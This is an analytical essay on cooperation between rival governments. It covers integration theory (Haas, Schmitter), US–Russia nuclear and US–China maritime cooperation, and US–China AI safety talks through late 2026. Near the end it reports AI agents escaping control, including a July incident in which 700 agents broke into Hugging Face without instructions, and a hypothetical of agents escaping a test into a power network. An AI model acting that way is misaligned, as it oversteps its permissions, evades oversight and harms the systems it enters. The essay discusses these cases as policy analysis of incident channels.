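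The two countries kept removing bomb-grade uranium of Russian origin from research reactors in other countries, and took the last of it out of Poland in September 2016. This work did not expose either side's secret sites, and both governments had a lasting interest in keeping such material out of other hands.

Schmitter's claim about timing needs changing to fit the Russian case, because a government may lose little by retreating at the end of a job as well as at the beginning. This cooperation had cost billions of dollars over more than twenty years, and scientists on both sides had become friends, yet both governments gave up most of it within two years. By 2013 the most dangerous missiles were gone and Russia could pay its own guards, so it had less to lose by leaving. A programme for dismantling old missiles has a natural end and becomes easier to give up as it succeeds, whereas the river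 commission is still needed because rivers keep flooding.

### Cancelled talks that came back

On 5 August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China announced that it was cancelling three sets of military meetings with the United States, including talks under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended five other kinds of cooperation, including climate talks.

Nothing in the maritime talks had caused the cancellation. The agreement stayed in force while the officers stopped meeting, and encounters at sea and in the air continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That period began well before the cancellation, so the figure does not show that the lack of talks made matters worse. In April 2024, officers from both sides met for the first time since December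 2021, in Honolulu, and discussed the same subjects under the same agreement.

This was a suspension rather than spill-back. In a suspension, the participants stop using an arrangement but keep their commitments and can later resume on the old terms, whereas in spill-back the commitments themselves shrink or disappear. The words governments choose do not reliably show which is happening. China cancelled the maritime talks, but they later resumed. Di Capua wrote of the "suspension" of the laboratory exchange in 1999, but it had still not resumed fifteen years later.

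During an interruption, an observer can at least check whether the legal agreement still stands, whether anyone is still assigned to run it, and whether both sides still have the problem it was meant to address. American and Chinese crews encountered each other at sea throughout the break, so both militaries still had a reason to talk. When the laboratories stopped meeting, neither government faced an emergency that forced it to reopen the exchange. A long suspension can also turn into spill-back without any further decision, as officials move to other posts and governments let an agreement expire.

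### Inside causes and outside causes

The spy scandal, the annexation of Crimea and the visit to Taiwan were part of the wider rivalry and did not grow out of disputes over nuclear seals, guards or safe distances at sea. Schmitter accepted that outside events could trigger decision cycles, but Lefkofridi and Schmitter suppose that the most important conflicts arise inside the cooperation, where they are also easier to resolve.

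The second half of that supposition fits these cases fairly well. Russia's complaint about liability in 2012 was an internal dispute, and the two governments settled it with a narrower agreement. The maritime talks also had an internal dispute. Chinese officers failed to appear for a scheduled session in December 2020 after the two sides disagreed about the agenda, but they were meeting again a year later. Outside shocks did more damage, closing the laboratory exchange, ending most of the work inside Russia and stopping the maritime talks for twenty months. These are only a few episodes, but disputes over the terms of cooperation, such as liability, seem easier to settle than those over outside issues, such as Taiwan.

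Similar outside shocks can have very different results, so outside events don't decide everything. Schimmelfennig compares the euro crisis with the crisis of the Schengen area, where Europeans cross borders without passport checks. Outside shocks set off both crises and led to bitter arguments over who should bear the burden. Governments preserved the common currency, but several brought back border checks and kept renewing them for years. Leaving the euro would have threatened a country's banks and savings, whereas any government could put police back on a border in a day.

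In the nuclear and naval cases too, a crisis in the rivalry largely determined when each interruption came, while the arrangement's own features had more influence on how much survived. Nuclear work in third countries continued after Russia annexed Crimea, and the maritime talks resumed because both militaries still needed them. Schmitter's sunk costs and loyal clients are among these features. But in the laboratory case, an unfair division of benefits mattered far less than fear of what the partner would do with its gains, which his equity hypothesis leaves out.

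Schmitter foresaw part of this difficulty. He conceded that his model predicts the first cycles poorly and that it "may never prove very predictive" for arrangements that stop growing early or have little effect at home. Technical cooperation between rivals is nearly always of this kind, so the Cox Report and Crimea do not refute the theory. An official who wants to know whether such an exchange will last another year would therefore learn more from following the rivalry than from asking the participants whether they are satisfied.

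## Why Haas called integration theory obsolescent

By the mid-1970s Ernst Haas had come to think that theories built around western Europe explained less and less of what the European Community's members did, as events outside the region increasingly influenced them. He made this case in a 1975 monograph, *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, and a 1976 article, *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*.

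Haas called integration theory obsolescent because he thought it was going out of date. He identified three assumptions it made about how governments behave, and argued that most European governments had stopped behaving that way since 1968, "although they did earlier". He did not claim that the theory had already been wrong in 1958, or that it was now useless. He wrote that it "retains its relevance" for more restricted purposes, though people often read the monograph's title as declaring the theory dead.

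Later writers tended to overlook the distinction. Cocks (1980), in *Towards a Marxist theory of European integration*, takes Haas to mean that the theory was obsolete for Europe, and Niemann and Schmitter put the word "obsolete" in quotation marks as if quoting him. Haas was partly responsible for the mistake, because in the footnote that defends the theory's remaining relevance, he also wrote that its emphasis on regions and end goals "becomes obsolete" once events undermine the assumptions behind it.

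Charles de Gaulle can't be the whole reason Haas lost faith, though *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) gives him as the simple explanation. De Gaulle left office in 1969, and most of Haas's evidence comes from later years. The Community might have resumed its earlier growth once he was gone. Roger Hansen, reviewing the field in 1973, did find integration "moving again" since a summit in The Hague in 1969, but haltingly and in no clear direction. Haas needed a cause that had outlasted de Gaulle, and he found it in the many ways rich industrial countries now affected one another, a good number of which had little to do with tariffs.

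### No final form

Haas's first failed assumption was that integration ends in a definable set of institutions. In 1958 he had defined integration as leading to a new political community on top of the old states, and many people pictured something like a federal government growing out of the Commission. After 1968 he saw a growing mixture of bodies, with no agreement on which would matter in the end.

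Research policy was one of Haas's examples. In January 1974 the Council of Ministers adopted commissioner Ralf Dahrendorf's plan for coordinating research and development, and set up a committee, CREST, to carry it out. Representatives of the Commission sat on it with the civil servants who made research policy in their own countries. Unlike the more junior officials on an earlier committee, these civil servants could commit their governments. CREST was to decide on the research the Community paid for, and to evaluate the national programmes jointly and adjust them where necessary.

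On Schmitter's scales, authority over research probably rose, since research now had a committee, CREST, that could commit governments. But much of the new authority went to national officials meeting under the Council, and the Commission gained rather little. CREST therefore advanced cooperation without moving towards a European government. Economic policy was more confused. A new committee replaced two older ones in February 1974 but apparently still had to compete with a third. The Commission chaired the new committee, while the third belonged to the Council.

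Haas also used Leon Lindberg's ratings of how much authority the Community had in different subjects over a series of earlier years, and added his own ratings for 1975. Rating each subject separately suits his argument because it can show authority rising in one field and falling in another, which a single rating for Europe as a whole would hide. The ratings are weaker evidence of change between Lindberg's last year and 1975, because Haas had replaced Lindberg as the rater and already believed that the old pattern had broken down.

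Other observers of the same institutions disagreed about what would come next. Walter Hallstein, the Commission's first president, was among those who thought the situation could not last and that summits of national leaders were harming integration. Donald Puchala, Paul Taylor and several others thought the existing mixture suited Europe and would probably stay. Haas expected governments to keep adjusting their institutions to new problems, and thought this was "unlikely to lead to any 'final' set of regional institutions".

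Haas was probably right about that. The European Union now has a parliament, a powerful court and a central bank, but its members still don't agree on what it is meant to become.

### Partners and outsiders

The second assumption was that governments would put ties with regional partners ahead of conflicting ties with outsiders. Neofunctionalists even had reason to expect outsiders to push the members closer together. Schmitter had argued in 1969 that a customs union puts non-members at a disadvantage, so they will object, and the members will need a common policy to answer them.

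Haas thought trade policy showed the opposite. The Treaty of Rome's procedure for negotiating trade agreements jointly was breaking down. Europeans were now making complex commercial agreements with eastern European countries, Brazil and parts of the Middle East. Some were purely bilateral, but others included joint machinery for consultation, which makes the evidence less clear. Haas conceded in the monograph that the record of a collective stance towards the outside world showed "ambivalence and lack of consistency".

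In an earlier case, in June 1971, the Community decided to give developing countries in general easier access to its market. Nau (1979), in *From integration to interdependence*, counts this as another departure from the old pattern. But the members made the decision together, and a case study that Nau reviews found that Commission officials had considerable influence on it. This complicates the argument further, because governments can evidently turn towards outsiders and still act together.

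The decline of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, was more damaging because Haas had once used its creation in 1957 as an example of spillover from coal and steel. For what happened afterwards, he drew on an earlier book by Nau, which documented how the European nuclear programme grew, decayed and lost its research projects one after another. The members still wanted nuclear power, but they could pursue it through national programmes or buy American reactors. Europe's space organisations and aircraft-building consortia had similar troubles.

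Euratom is only partial evidence that the second assumption failed. A government that protects its own reactor industry puts itself before its partners, which is not quite the same as putting outsiders first. The joint research programme, taken alone, looks like spill-back. But Euratom's treaty stayed in force, and its inspectors still check civil nuclear material. Euratom as a whole is therefore closer to the unnamed cell that holds the renewed US–China science agreement, where cooperation covers fewer subjects with about the same authority.

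### Small steps that did not add up

Haas's third assumption is "disjointed incrementalism", which means that officials make one small decision at a time, without an overall plan and often under a deadline, and deal with the consequences when they appear. Early neofunctionalists relied on this habit because ministers might refuse to take a step if they could foresee where it led. Since they couldn't, a decision about steel could leave them with a problem in transport that they had never meant to take on.

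Farm prices show how that process could stall. The Community set them in a common unit of account, and each government converted them into its own currency. Suppose a tonne of wheat costs 100 units and a unit is worth 5 francs, so a French farmer receives 500 francs. If France devalues until a unit is worth 5.5 francs, the farmer should receive 550 francs, which makes bread more expensive in France. The French government may prefer to keep the old rate for farm goods. French wheat then still costs 500 francs, but 500 francs is now only about 91 units. It undercuts German wheat at 100 units unless the difference is charged at the border.

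Some people expected this problem to produce monetary union. According to the political scientist Loukas Tsoukalis, quoted by Nau, they reasoned that common prices required fixed exchange rates, fixed rates required governments to coordinate their economic policies, and a full monetary union would follow. The governments instead introduced special exchange rates for farm goods and adjusted them as they went along. The problem did push officials to take small steps, but those steps kept the farm policy going without extending cooperation to anything else.

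Haas attributed such disappointments to turbulence. He borrowed the term from Fred Emery and Eric Trist, who had used it in 1965 to describe organisations' environments. In a turbulent field, so many countries, subjects and aims affect one another that officials become unsure what causes what and which of their aims should come first.

Energy policy after the oil price rises of 1973 and 1974 is an example. During the coal surplus of 1959, ministers had argued about whether to limit production of a single fuel. An energy minister in 1974 who wanted more nuclear power had to consider inflation, the environment and relations with both Washington and the oil exporters. A decision that helped with one of these could make another worse, and most of the people whose reactions mattered were outside the Community. According to Cocks, the central point of the 1975 argument was that European officials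 were looking for European answers to international problems.

Ruggie and colleagues instead take turbulence to be Haas's own term for politicisation, in which voters and parties start to care about European decisions and quiet bargaining among experts becomes harder. In the 1976 article, Haas puts much more weight on the problems the Community faced. The two ideas overlap, but a politicised Community needs public support, while one whose problems have outgrown it needs a larger forum.

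Haas also used "crisis" in an unusual sense, to mean a gradual growth of doubt among people who make decisions together rather than a sudden danger. Schmitter's decision cycles are much easier to follow when a crisis can be dated. If doubt builds over five years while the committees keep meeting, it is hard to tell when one cycle ends and the next begins.

### Fragmented issue linkage

Haas thought that under these conditions governments were starting to make decisions in a new way, which he called fragmented issue linkage. They see that several issues affect one another, but they link only some of them and have no master plan. If the river commission worked incrementally, it would buy better sensors after a chemical spill, while a commission that planned everything would redesign farming, shipping and industry along the whole river. Under fragmented issue linkage, the two governments settle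 pollution together with electricity prices and a neighbour's dam because these happen to be pressing at the same time. Two rivals might deal with AI safety during trade talks in much the same way.

Haas's example was an understanding between France and West Germany on fighting recession and inflation. The two governments agreed on their aims and on who would do what in which order, so this was more than a small step in cooperation. But they also meant to coordinate the package with changes in American economic policy and negotiations with developing countries. The most important bargain between the Community's two largest founding members therefore depended partly on countries outside the Community.

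The evidence that this style had replaced small steps is thin. In February 1975 the Commission's president, François-Xavier Ortoli, presented the European Parliament with a programme that included a research institute, an export bank and support for firms trying out new energy technologies. Haas found neither a thorough plan nor a pure case of issue linkage in it. He called European leaders' actions a "cognitively inchoate effort to cope with the unexpected". He thought they had lost faith in the old methods but had not yet reconsidered their aims.

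The Commission tried to offer broader packages, encouraged by summits in Paris in 1972 and Copenhagen in 1973. According to Nau, national governments quickly took them apart. That suggests the old habit was still strong, at least in the capitals. The methods of early integration had not vanished. In a set of case studies, Rosenthal credits Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the Commission, with a strong part in the new farm policy guidelines of 1971, and a group of monetary experts with winning the Council's approval that year for economic and monetary union. Nau cautions that Rosenthal interviewed national officials only in Brussels, where they tend to be friendlier to the Community than their colleagues at home. The Council's approval did not lead to a common currency that decade.

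Haas makes his best case against the first of the three assumptions. His evidence on outsiders is mixed, and the change he noticed in the third case was, by his own account, only beginning.

### The forecast or the typology

Haas's argument clearly damages the forecast that technical cooperation will lead to political union, but it is less obvious whether it also damages Schmitter's list of other outcomes. Schmitter's seven strategies don't assume a final institution, so a government can pursue spill-around or encapsulation for fifty years without moving towards one.

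Haas did not treat the list as part of what had failed. In a footnote to the 1976 article, he wrote that the models devised by Joseph Nye and Schmitter showed how both integration and disintegration may occur. He also saw no collapse in the Community. Lindberg had distinguished six types of bargaining, from the least cooperative to the most, and Haas found only the middle four. De Gaulle in 1965 and the British prime minister Harold Wilson in 1975 had both threatened to block everyone else, but each wanted particular concessions and withdrew the threat after getting some of them. At the other extreme, richer members had hardly begun to give up benefits for poorer ones. Schmitter's terms cover arrangements like this, which fall somewhere between union and breakdown.

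Nau, by contrast, regarded the attempt to explain disintegration as the best sign that the approach was declining, because an approach that tries to account for a thing and its opposite "is likely to account for neither". The objection is fair if the theory only supplies a name for whatever happens, but it has less force if researchers can use the theory to predict which conditions will produce which result.

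Schmitter did list conditions, but some of them, such as the loosely defined range in his equity hypothesis, were too vague to serve as such a test. Turbulence makes that hypothesis even harder to apply, because officials in a turbulent field may have no clear expectation to compare with what they received. These problems weaken the explanation of how governments choose among the strategies more than they weaken the strategies' names, since an observer can record that scope and authority both fell without knowing why.

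The second assumption exposes another gap. In November 1974 eight of the Community's nine members joined the new International Energy Agency with the United States, Japan and others, while France stayed out. An observer who counted only what the nine did together could record stagnation in energy policy, even though most of their governments were cooperating more than before. Schmitter's two scales apply to one set of participants at a time, so they can mislead when a subject moves to a larger forum.

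Haas's broader remedy was to bring the study of regional integration under the study of changing interdependence. Moravcsik uses a line from the 1975 monograph making this proposal as an epigraph in *The Choice for Europe* (1998). Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had proposed something similar, but thought integration theory would be most useful once scholars removed its focus on regions and end goals. Haas disagreed with removing that focus. Countries can depend on each other without building anything together, so a theory that ignored where cooperation was going would be about something other than integration. Nau, despite his doubts, agreed with Haas on this point.

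### The theory comes back

Haas's verdict had more effect on the academic field than on the Community. According to Ruggie and colleagues, nobody wanted to defend a theory that its founder had given up. Of the ten scholars who contributed to the main collection on regional integration in 1971, only Donald Puchala was still writing about the subject ten years later.

In 1986 the members signed the Single European Act. They promised to remove the remaining barriers to trade inside the Community by the end of 1992 and accepted more majority voting so that one government could not hold up the work. Hardly anyone had predicted that the Community's scope and authority would both grow. After Germany reunified, the members agreed at Maastricht in 1991 to create a common currency, which they had rejected several times before. Emanuel Adler later remarked that Haas had been wrong about being wrong.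 The Treaty of Rome had created an organisation with limited authority and purposes, and Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, describe today's union as a very different "quasi-constitutional, federal entity".

These events show that the stagnation of the 1970s was not permanent, but they are weaker evidence of why it ended. Governments might have agreed on a single market because firms and Commission officials pressed them to, as neofunctionalists would expect, or because each had decided that it would gain. Ruggie and colleagues defend Haas by pointing out that his theory set no date by which spillover had to happen, although his 1958 forecast did have a deadline. Because a decade of stagnation can't refute a theory with no deadline, a later revival gives it only modest support.

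The revival was also confined to Europe, which left an older objection in place. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, notes that the new enthusiasm did not show that spillover happened anywhere else.

Ruggie and colleagues, writing soon after the euro came into use, praised it as a historic success but thought spillovers might be running out. The union already had some part in almost every field of policy, and its designers had deliberately kept the central bank apart from the Commission and from interest groups. Only energy and parts of transport seemed likely to produce more spillovers. But pessimistic forecasts about integration have not proved much more accurate than optimistic ones. Within a decade, the euro crisis had led governments to put the central bank in charge of supervising large commercial banks.

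### Schmitter's refusal and Haas's last view

Schmitter never accepted Haas's verdict, and in a 2002 essay he tried to revive neofunctionalism. He complained that most of the newer theories of European integration only supplied terms for describing what had just happened, without any hypothesis that later events could prove wrong. He also gave "obsolescent" a more favourable meaning. He argued that a theory about how participants change should need revision as they do, so neofunctionalism, in favourable conditions, predicts its own obsolescence. He admitted that Haas had not meant this.

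He defended the theory but listed many errors in it. Links between sectors had taken effect more slowly than neofunctionalists expected, and interest groups had found it harder to organise across borders. The Commission had led only occasionally, depending a good deal on its president. The theory didn't cover new members joining, and it gave too little weight to the European court. When the public finally took an interest, it hindered integration more than it helped.

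Schmitter also conceded that shocks and policy ideas from outside Europe had mattered more than he and his colleagues had allowed, which was a large part of what Haas had argued in the 1970s. They differed mainly over how to respond. Schmitter wanted to add these outside influences to the model, whereas Haas had wanted to make the model part of a theory of the wider world. Three years later Schmitter still recommended a revised version of the model, though only as perhaps the best place to start.

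Haas returned to the subject in a 2001 essay and in a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe*. He finished the introduction a few weeks before he died in 2003, and it was published the next year. Accounts of the essay conflict. Schmitter lists it as a second declaration of obsolescence, after the one in 1975. Ruggie and colleagues, including Schmitter, instead date the two declarations to 1971 and 1975. Rosamond reads the essay as an attempt to show that the theory still mattered. Haas was clearer in the introduction, where he wrote that neofunctionalism "is no longer obsolescent".

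His reason had to do with changing aims. In the monograph he had blamed much of the earlier disappointment on a failure to allow for them. Officials and firms who wanted integration in 1955 might want something else in 1970. The late version of the theory includes this kind of change. People pursue interests that come from their values, and if they fail, they may rethink the values as well as the methods. Haas called this a "soft" form of rational choice and connected it with constructivism, the view that states and other participants form their interests and identities partly through their dealings with one another.

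This repairs the fault Haas found in 1975, but if motives can change in either direction, the theory has to include what changes them, or it will fit every outcome after the event. Rosamond, who is sympathetic, grants that constructivism and neofunctionalism start from assumptions that may be irreconcilable. Mattli, who is harsher, thinks methodological flaws in some of Haas's later theorising damaged the contribution his brilliant early work had made to the study of other regions.

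Haas applied the revised theory only to certain groups of countries. He counted the lack of spillover in Latin America as a success for the theory, because he had said in 1968 that it applied only to places with industrial economies, strong parties and interest groups, and leaders who compete for power under a democratic constitution. This gives his earlier work slightly too much credit, since he and his colleagues had set out in the early 1960s to build a theory that would hold anywhere. China's one-party system does not meet the last of the 1968 conditions, so Haas's change of mind about Europe gives no reason to expect spillover between China and the United States.

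## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety

The American and Chinese governments have no joint institution for AI safety, so they have dealt with it at leaders' summits and in a few meetings between officials. They have set up two dialogues on AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the first at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and it met once. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed on the second in September 2026.

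### Geneva, May 2024

The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. American officials told reporters beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over US controls on technology exports.

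Each delegation explained how its government saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The two governments then published separate summaries. Both described the talks as constructive but had little else in common. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI industry, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side promised anything, and they set no date for another meeting.

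In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. According to the Chinese summary of his visit, the two governments meant to hold a second round of talks on AI at an appropriate time. They had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. This time the two governments' summaries matched. Both leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

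The first of these statements was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 the American official Paul Dean had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so six months later, in a meeting with the American president.

The commitment is political, with no legal force and no way to verify that either side keeps it. It also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with six minutes to decide gives the order, a human has kept control, even though everything the president knew came from the machine. The Lima statement leaves the use of AI in early warning, targeting and intelligence analysis to each military. Since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, the promise probably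 required little change from either.

### 2025: tariffs instead of AI

The dialogue on AI lapsed when Trump returned to office, and the two governments do not appear to have held any official meeting on AI safety in 2025. They spent much of the year fighting over tariffs and rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led trade consultations to contain the dispute. A year later those consultations, which had not dealt with AI safety before, became the setting for the new dialogue.

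Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October. The first Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market. The Chinese summary of the meeting named AI among several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, but gave no plan for it.

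### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi announced what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn.

The United States and China got no further than the idea of talks on AI. Officials speaking anonymously to reporters suggested that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI risk, but The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. The leaders had discussed autonomous weapons and the misuse of AI models only in outline. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, likewise report that in May the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University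 (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive ten days after the visit, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

The summit created a Board of Trade, but the board apparently could not take up AI. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that it seemed to be for "non-sensitive goods", which left AI, advanced chips and export controls to be handled elsewhere or not at all.

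### New York, September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of the trade consultations, four days before the main talks of Xi's visit to Washington. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. The officials used part of the round to discuss AI.

The two governments described that part very differently. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives it one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to reach a common view of the main risks. He named AI agents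 that escape control and attackers who work for no government. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code.

Bessent had in mind a July incident in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting without instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He blamed OpenAI's management and said the AI companies were free to slow their research whenever they liked. He did not suggest that governments should agree on a pace for them.

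On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026) and said follow-up work would go through the same channel. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but diplomats and national security officials ran those. The officials in charge in 2026 were also negotiating tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce due to expire on 10 November.

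### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and on 26 September the two governments published the results of the summit, both including AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That was accurate when they wrote it on 25 September, but the results published the next day mean it needs a qualification.

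These are political commitments, which the two governments announced in parallel. Neither appears to have published a joint text on AI, and nothing in the announcements suggests a legal obligation.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House added that the two leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably one of vocabulary, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, so a reader could take the American name to cover only future machines.

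The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although some analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Separately from the AI channel, the two governments agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November.

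### How an incident channel might work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses, and their government has a few hours to decide whether it is under attack. An American official who could reach the right person in Beijing might explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion, list the systems the agents had entered, and pass on technical details that would help shut them out.

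The company would first have to notice the escape and tell its own government. American officials would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and someone with the authority to pass the message to superiors would have to be on duty in Beijing. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack might well send the same one.

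EconoTimes reported on 17 November that no public statement specified who would staff the channel between the two governments, which incidents either side should report or what should follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

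Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He argues that the channel requires both countries only to admit that they are vulnerable, not to trust each other, and that it could become their first arrangement specifically for AI crises. He wants it to have designated contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Washington suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

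Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it well. He also notes that it leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident. Earlier direct lines give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These failures had little to do with equipment, since a government that is angry or has not yet decided what to say may choose not to answer.

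### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that this meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement. China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject, so pre-release testing was at that point an American expectation, not a shared agenda item.

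The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The account does not mention a reply from Trump on the subject, any agreement on AI, or military uses of AI.

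Bessent's account went much further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an interview he gave the day after the meeting. He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip and described it in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

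The first of these versions would require a person to take part each time an armed drone chose a target, while the last would let a commander order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with both what Bessent described and a much vaguer exchange. Until China confirms the military part or someone publishes a text, the Lima statement of 2024 remains the firmer commitment, because both governments recorded it in the same terms.

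It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which could count as the round. But by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session between officials, named participants or published a result. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month and reported no outcome. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it.

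Both governments have agreed to create the incident channel, but neither appears to have announced that it is in operation. In November, Bessent was still describing it as something they were setting up.

### Summits, UN bodies and safety institutes

The United States and China also discuss AI in larger groups, where they have sometimes signed the same non-binding texts.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | China |
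|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Declaration on AI risks, Bletchley Park summit, Britain | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
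| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris summit | Did not sign | Signed |
| February 2026 | Commitments on military AI, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI | Against | In favour |
| February 2026 | Declaration of the New Delhi summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |

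China has consistently preferred the United Nations, where it can count on support from many developing countries. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The Trump administration rejects the idea that international bodies should govern AI. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. In February 2026, when it voted on the panel's 40 members, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

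Government AI safety institutes do part of the technical work of testing advanced models. In November 2024, the week after the Lima summit, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member and had no single institute that could have joined. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and research bodies presented a joint counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which remains outside the network.

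The network has since dropped the word "safety". In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network replaced "safety" in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The American center examines Chinese models as a competitor's products. In September 2025 it published an evaluation, conducted without Chinese officials, that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. By contrast, Bessent's exchange of testing methods, if it goes ahead, would require each side to explain to the other how it finds faults in its own systems.

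### Scientists' dialogues and limits on capability

Unofficial talks began before the official ones. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun works, have brought together American and Chinese experts, some of them former officials, to discuss AI in national security. One product of these talks is a glossary, so that each side knows what the other means by a term. The glossary matters because the two governments still use different names even for their own dialogue.

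The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between computer scientists, began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The leading participants include the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese researcher Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The scientists proposed red lines for AI in the statement they signed in Beijing in March 2024. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. A government that adopted such a rule would have to stop companies from building or releasing systems with the prohibited ability, whatever their intended use.

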